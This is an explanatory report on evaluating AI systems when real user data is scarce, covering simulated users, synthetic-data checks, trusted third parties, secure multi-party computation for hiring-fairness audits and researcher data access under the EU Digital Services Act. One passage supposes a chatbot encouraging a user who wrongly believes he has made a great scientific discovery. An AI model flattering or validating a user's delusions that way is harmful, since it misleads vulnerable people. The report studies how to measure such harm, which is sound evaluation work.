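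The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, so the simulation made its job easier. The models were also poor judges of the service, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did.

The study's participants were acting out assigned roles, so they may not have behaved like customers with their own money at stake. Most were English speakers in the United States. The results also may not apply to long emotional conversations.

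*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real behaviours and invented others. Two simulators with different strengths came closer to real users when combined than either did alone.

Synthetic messages can come from a model trained on real users' messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes one such model, UserLM, as producing more realistic messages than a model that has only been told to act like a user. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, UserLM-8B scored 62 out of 100 for overall realism, compared with 76 for the best ordinary model and 93 when groups of people were compared with each other. The researchers attributed its weak results to trouble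 following complex instructions. Training such a model also requires someone to collect and keep real messages, the very records it is meant to replace.

Better prompting did not solve the problem in a small trial. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, it became more realistic in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### What simulated users can test

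Simulation suits scenarios that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. An evaluator can simulate a user who becomes convinced that he has made a great scientific discovery, run the conversation 500 times with each new model, and count how often the chatbot encourages him. If one model encourages him in 40 per cent of runs and another in 5 per cent, the comparison is informative even though the user is artificial. The comparison is more convincing if several different simulators rank the models in the same order.

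Simulation can't show how often harm happens, because the evaluator decides how many simulated users are in danger. The real rate depends on two quantities:

rate of harm = share of conversations with the dangerous situation × chance of a harmful response in that situation

Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully in 20 per cent of simulated crises. If one real conversation in 1,000 involves such a crisis, harmful responses occur in one conversation in 5,000, but if only one in 100,000 does, they occur in one in 500,000. Only data about real use can show how common these crises are. Even the 20 per cent figure may be wrong if people in a crisis write differently from the simulator.

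Simulation is also a poor way to discover unforeseen kinds of harm because, like a test with invented cases of misuse, it mainly covers what its designers thought to include. The politeness of simulated users makes this worse, because a user who never gets angry or refuses to drop a subject will not lead the chatbot into conversations where anger or persistence matters.

### Checks before relying on a substitute

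Most of these checks require real data, so the company should run them before it deletes the originals.

1. **Check that the substitute keeps the relevant link.** For a fairness test, compare the real and synthetic tables of group against outcome. A good average match across all columns is not enough.
2. **Test it on a known gap.** Alter a copy of the real records so that the model treats two groups differently by ten percentage points, make synthetic records from that copy and see whether the audit finds the gap. Repeat with no gap, to check for false alarms.
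3. **Report the error for each group.** With noisy totals, divide the noise by the size of the smallest group. If the result is larger than the disparity under study, treat the question as unresolved.
4. **Attack the data.** Use membership inference on synthetic records and re-identification on trimmed ones, and include the most isolated people among the targets.
5. **Compare simulated users with people.** Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the people's results rank the models differently, the evaluator should not rely on the simulated ranking.

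## Giving evaluators access through trusted third parties

Synthetic records often lose the disparity an audit is meant to detect, so some tests have to use real records. A trusted third party is an independent body that holds data or runs computations so that the evaluator or the company doesn't have to see the raw records. It can host a secure research room, run the evaluator's code, or store half of each sensitive answer while the company stores the other half. These arrangements all need the company's cooperation, but a law can also give researchers or regulators a right to data the company would rather not share.

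| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who sees individual records | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research room | The company or a host, such as a statistics office | Approved evaluators | Results that staff have checked |
| Running the evaluator's code | The company or an intermediary | The holder's own staff | Results that the holder approves |
| Split storage with secure multi-party computation (MPC) | Two organisations, with one share each | Nobody, once the answers are split | Totals and rates for groups |
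| Access by right | The company, until it has to provide the data | Vetted researchers or regulators | Whatever the terms of access allow |

### Secure research rooms

A secure research room is a locked-down office or remote desktop where approved evaluators can read records but not copy them. Staff check each result before it leaves, for example to remove totals that cover only two or three people. National statistics offices have long let researchers use confidential records this way.

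A room suits studies of harm to users, because the evaluator can read whole conversations and follow up anything unexpected. But it is slow and depends on trust. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for outside audits, points out in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that auditors may have to fly in, and that owners may admit only people they trust highly. The rental platform probably could not use a room for ethnicity answers it collected under Article 4a, which bans access by other parties.

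### Running the evaluator's code

The evaluator can also send the analysis to the data. OpenMined's software, PySyft, organises this, and the research group EleutherAI describes how it worked in a demonstration with a language model's training text:

1. The developer supplies mock data, which has the same format as the real data but invented values.
2. The evaluator writes code and tests it on the mock data.
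3. The developer reviews the code and can ask for changes.
4. The approved code runs on the real data, and the evaluator receives the result.

The mock data only needs the right format, so the flaws Zaccour and colleagues found in synthetic data do not affect the result. The reviewer has to check for code that would release personal data, such as a query that returns the longest email in the corpus.

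Access like this would let outsiders search a corpus for hazardous text or test a model for memorization. However, the demonstration used a fictional AI laboratory, according to the code page for OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval*. The demonstration therefore shows that the software can handle the steps, but not that a developer would let outsiders query its training data.

OpenMined installed its software at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, and four outside researchers used it to query logs of how users interacted with the companies' recommender systems, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website. The work with Dailymotion was part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) calls it the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for outside research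 on social media platforms. The pilot was small, and both companies had agreed to take part.

As with the Article 4a audit, the evaluator has to trust that the company left no records out. The company could also reject code because it expects an embarrassing result. An independent intermediary would reduce both problems by holding a copy of the data and reviewing the code, but then another organisation would have the records.

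### Splitting each answer between two holders

Computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the Spanish job site InfoJobs used MPC, which computes a joint result from data that each party keeps to itself, to design a way of checking whether a hiring system treats groups equally, as He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) describe in *Co-designing for Compliance*. The employer works with a third party, such as a research centre:

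1. After learning the result of an application, the candidate visits a page that the third party runs and can consent to give details such as ethnicity. A code links the answer to the application.
2. The third party turns the answer into a number and adds a random number, called a mask.
3. The employer receives the masked number as its share. The third party keeps the mask with its sign reversed as the other share, then deletes the originals.
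4. The two organisations' computers work on the shares together, along with the employer's records of who progressed, without revealing anyone's answer to either side.
5. Only figures for groups come out, such as the percentage of each group that the employer shortlisted.

Suppose the candidate's group has the code 2 and the mask is 17. The employer's share is 2 + 17 = 19, and the third party's share is −17. The third party deletes the 2 and the 17. The employer cannot tell which group 19 stands for, because it could also be group 1 with a mask of 18 or group 3 with a mask of 16. The joint computation adds the two shares to get 2, but neither side can see this step.

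Masks this small would not be safe. If masks ran only from 1 to 20 and group codes from 1 to 3, a share of 23 could only come from group 3. Real systems draw masks from a huge range and make the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that every share is equally likely whatever the answer was.

To count the members of group 2, the computers first turn each hidden code into a hidden 1 for members and a hidden 0 for everyone else, which requires them to exchange more masked numbers. The rest is addition:

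| Candidate | Hidden value | Mask | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | −8 |
| **Total** | 2 | | 27 | −25 |

Each side adds up its own column, and the difference between the totals, 27 − 25 = 2, is the number of members in the group. Neither side has learned which candidates they are. The computers can count the shortlisted members in a similar way and divide that count by the total number of members to get the group's shortlisting rate.

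Candidates give their consent to the third party because an employer, like the rental platform, has too much power over applicants for their consent to be legally reliable. The employer never learns who answered. If a candidate declines, the third party makes shares of a dummy value, −1, and the computation leaves that person out. Article 4a's conditions should not apply because the arrangement relies on consent. But He and colleagues present it as a proposal, and they want EU guidance on who may act as the third party and how often companies should run the checks.

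### What InfoJobs tested

InfoJobs ran the computation on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates, covering 8,429 job offers from January to June 2024. It took about 46 minutes.

The run used only age and gender, which are not special category data and which candidates could already choose to enter on the site. The team left out ethnicity because using it would have required new data collection and more legal work, and would probably have limited the test to a small pilot. InfoJobs also acted as the third party, storing the two sets of shares separately. The run therefore shows that the computation is fast enough for regular checks on a large job site, but it provides no evidence that candidates would tell an outside body their ethnicity or that two independent organisations could run the system together.

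The researchers tested accuracy separately by generating pools of 10 to 10,000 synthetic candidates and comparing the protocol's results with an ordinary calculation. The average difference was about one part in a billion. MPC is this accurate because, unlike differential privacy, it adds no noise. Its results are still subject to sampling error.

A data scientist, with help from colleagues, spent about five months on the project, mostly joining databases, calculating figures in advance and designing a dashboard. Staff found the results harder to interpret than to compute, partly because EU discrimination law sets no standard for how large a difference between groups must be to count as suspicious.

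### Boston's wage gap

Boston has used MPC with real data from many organisations. More than 50 of the city's biggest employers had pledged to help close the gender wage gap and contribute data, but their lawyers and human resources staff blocked the transfer, according to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*. The university then built a system that splits each employer's payroll data into pieces and masks them with random numbers. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the survey, sees only the combined figures.

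The 2025 survey covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that women earned 12 cents less than men for every dollar, down from 21 cents in 2023. The gap between white employees and employees of colour grew from 27 to 31 cents.

Boston's comparison of average pay between groups is much like a comparison of rejection rates, though it was not an AI evaluation. It shows that using MPC can persuade cautious lawyers to release data they had refused to share. But Boston's employers had an easier task than the rental platform because they could supply demographic information along with the payroll data.

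Another weakness of the survey is that it produces totals, so the researchers could not tell why men's pay had fallen while women's stayed fairly stable. Employers also choose whether to take part, and those that did employ only about 11 per cent of the area's workers, so some of the change since 2023 could reflect which employers joined.

### Who volunteers

A fairness check based on consent covers only the people who agree to it. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, recruited 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 responses. Participants rated how acceptable they found different features of an MPC arrangement:

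| Feature | Average acceptance, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Anonymisation and encryption alone | 76.2 |
| The same, with storage split between organisations | 86.5 |
| A commercial company as third party | 56.7 |
| A non-profit organisation as third party | 72.8 |
| A research centre as third party | 76.9 |
| No payment | 40.3 |
| A $5 gift card | 79.9 |

The participants were paid survey takers rating a hypothetical arrangement, so their ratings do not predict how many real applicants would answer. Still, the choice of third party mattered more than the cryptography did. Payment had the largest influence when participants chose between complete arrangements, even though they ranked it near the bottom when asked directly what was important to them. Paying applicants could bring in more answers, but it could also pressure people who need the money and so weaken their consent.

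Non-white participants in this survey were no less willing than white participants. They gave anonymisation and encryption alone an average score of 80.2, compared with 73.6 among white participants.

If a university collected the answers for the rental platform and 20 per cent of users disclosed their ethnicity instead of 10 per cent, the platform would have to ask roughly 350,000 users instead of 700,000. The result could still be biased if the users who disclosed their ethnicity differed from those who didn't.

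The joint computation could help detect this by counting how many accepted and rejected applicants answered, without revealing who they were. It could not break those counts down by ethnicity, because nobody knows the ethnicity of people who declined. The InfoJobs team suggests reporting a range that allows for the missing answers, but warns that the range may be too wide to act on.

### Small groups

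MPC hides the inputs to a calculation but still reveals the result. The InfoJobs dashboard can show figures for a single job offer and supports daily monitoring. If it counts 12 members of an ethnic group among a job's applicants on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and the employer received a new share from only one applicant in between, the employer can work out that applicant's ethnicity.

The two organisations could withhold figures for small groups or update them less often. They could also add noise to the figures, as in differential privacy, but this would make them somewhat less accurate. All three measures make the smallest minorities harder to study, so MPC does not remove the conflict between protecting a small group's privacy and measuring how a model treats it.

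### Collusion and false records

If the employer and the third party add their shares, 19 and −17, they recover the candidate's answer. The protocol assumes that they won't, and that both will run the computation correctly even if they are curious about the answers. In the InfoJobs test, one company held both sets of shares, so splitting the answers didn't protect candidates from the company itself. A thief would normally have to break into two organisations, but a government could order both to hand over their shares. Dividing each answer among three organisations in different countries would make both theft and government access harder.

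Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can't detect missing or false records either, but the third party could, by asking volunteers what result they received and comparing the totals with the employer's.

### Who pays

Grants have paid for much of this work. An EU research programme supported the InfoJobs project. Two US government agencies, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, supported a version of Boston's system that Massachusetts uses for wage reporting, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $6 million grant to OpenMined for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems.

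Grants suit pilots better than a service that has to guard people's answers for years. If the employer pays instead, the third party may hesitate to upset its client. A regulator could avoid this by charging companies a fee and choosing the third party itself. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, since it requires the largest online platforms to pay the European Commission an annual fee for their own supervision (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

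### Is a third party one more risk?

Privacy advocates can object that giving a third party sensitive data creates one more place for it to leak. This is a good objection when the third party keeps a full copy of the records. A secure research room may not create another copy, but it still lets more people see the records.

Once the third party has split an answer, no one holds it whole. But under the InfoJobs protocol the third party sees the answer first, so the candidate's privacy depends on the third party deleting the original answer, 2. Deleting the mask, 17, adds little, because anyone who sees −17 can work it out. A safer design would split the answer on the candidate's own phone, so that no organisation received it.

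Split storage also makes deletion easier. If the third party erases −17, the employer's 19 becomes meaningless, so either organisation can carry out an erasure request even if the other is slow or unwilling. Until a share is erased, both are best treated as pseudonymised data, and storage limitation still applies. But candidates could consent to their data being kept for two years, which would avoid the early deletion required by Article 4a and let the organisations test an old and a new version of the model on the same people.

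The reply is therefore convincing for a fairness test with a clear question, provided the two organisations are truly independent. It is much weaker for studies of harm to users, which may need someone to read whole conversations.

### Access by right under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services. They can ask the company directly for data that is already public on its service. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status, and the regulator then requests the data from the company, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Ireland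 handles most applications because most of the companies have their EU base there.

The research must concern a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content or serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. Applicants also need a data protection assessment, strict security and independence from commercial interests, and must apply separately for each platform, according to conference notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

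The route to internal data opened in late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Bruns noted that regulators had still not approved any applications.

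*If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is a research team's account of applying for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the regulator found that the team had not proved their status as researchers, their independence from commercial interests or their ability to keep the data secure. Two of the researchers had taken part in an earlier pilot on how the procedure should work. The conditions protect users, but if specialists struggle to meet them, a small research group has little chance without help.

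A long wait for access is also a problem when companies delete data on schedule. The TikTok team waited about 16 weeks for an answer. By then, a chatbot company with a 30-day retention window would have deleted every conversation it held on the day of the application. A right of access cannot recover those conversations, so applicants should ask for data that the company has not yet recorded.

Enforcement has so far focused on public data. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, a decision that Marsh and Seiling (2026) examine in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The online marketplace AliExpress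 avoided a fine over data access by making commitments.

### Does Article 40 cover AI chatbots?

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, so Article 40 applies to OpenAI from January 2027. The Commission was already investigating X's chatbot, Grok, under the same law, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

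It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They also see a case for covering the chat function, because OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to the search engine, which could include chat.

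On the narrow reading, a vetted researcher could study how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not its conversations with the man who believed he had made a great discovery in physics. Those conversations are private, so the route for public data would not cover them either. On the wide reading, Article 40 could give researchers the long user histories that studies of harm lack.

### What government evaluators can obtain

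Most outside tests of general-purpose AI models, including those by governments, consist of sending prompts and examining the answers. Singapore's government AI safety institute and AVERI, an organisation that audits AI, both tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. The tests ran in secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor. Neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

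This design keeps test questions secret, so the developer cannot train its next model on them. But the evaluators gained access to a model without getting access to its training text or anyone's conversations.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can demand information from covered services and require them to explain their algorithms. A government evaluator that wants user data from other AI companies may need their agreement. Companies might agree more readily if the evaluator used an enclave, where it could run its own classifier on stored conversations and receive only the totals.
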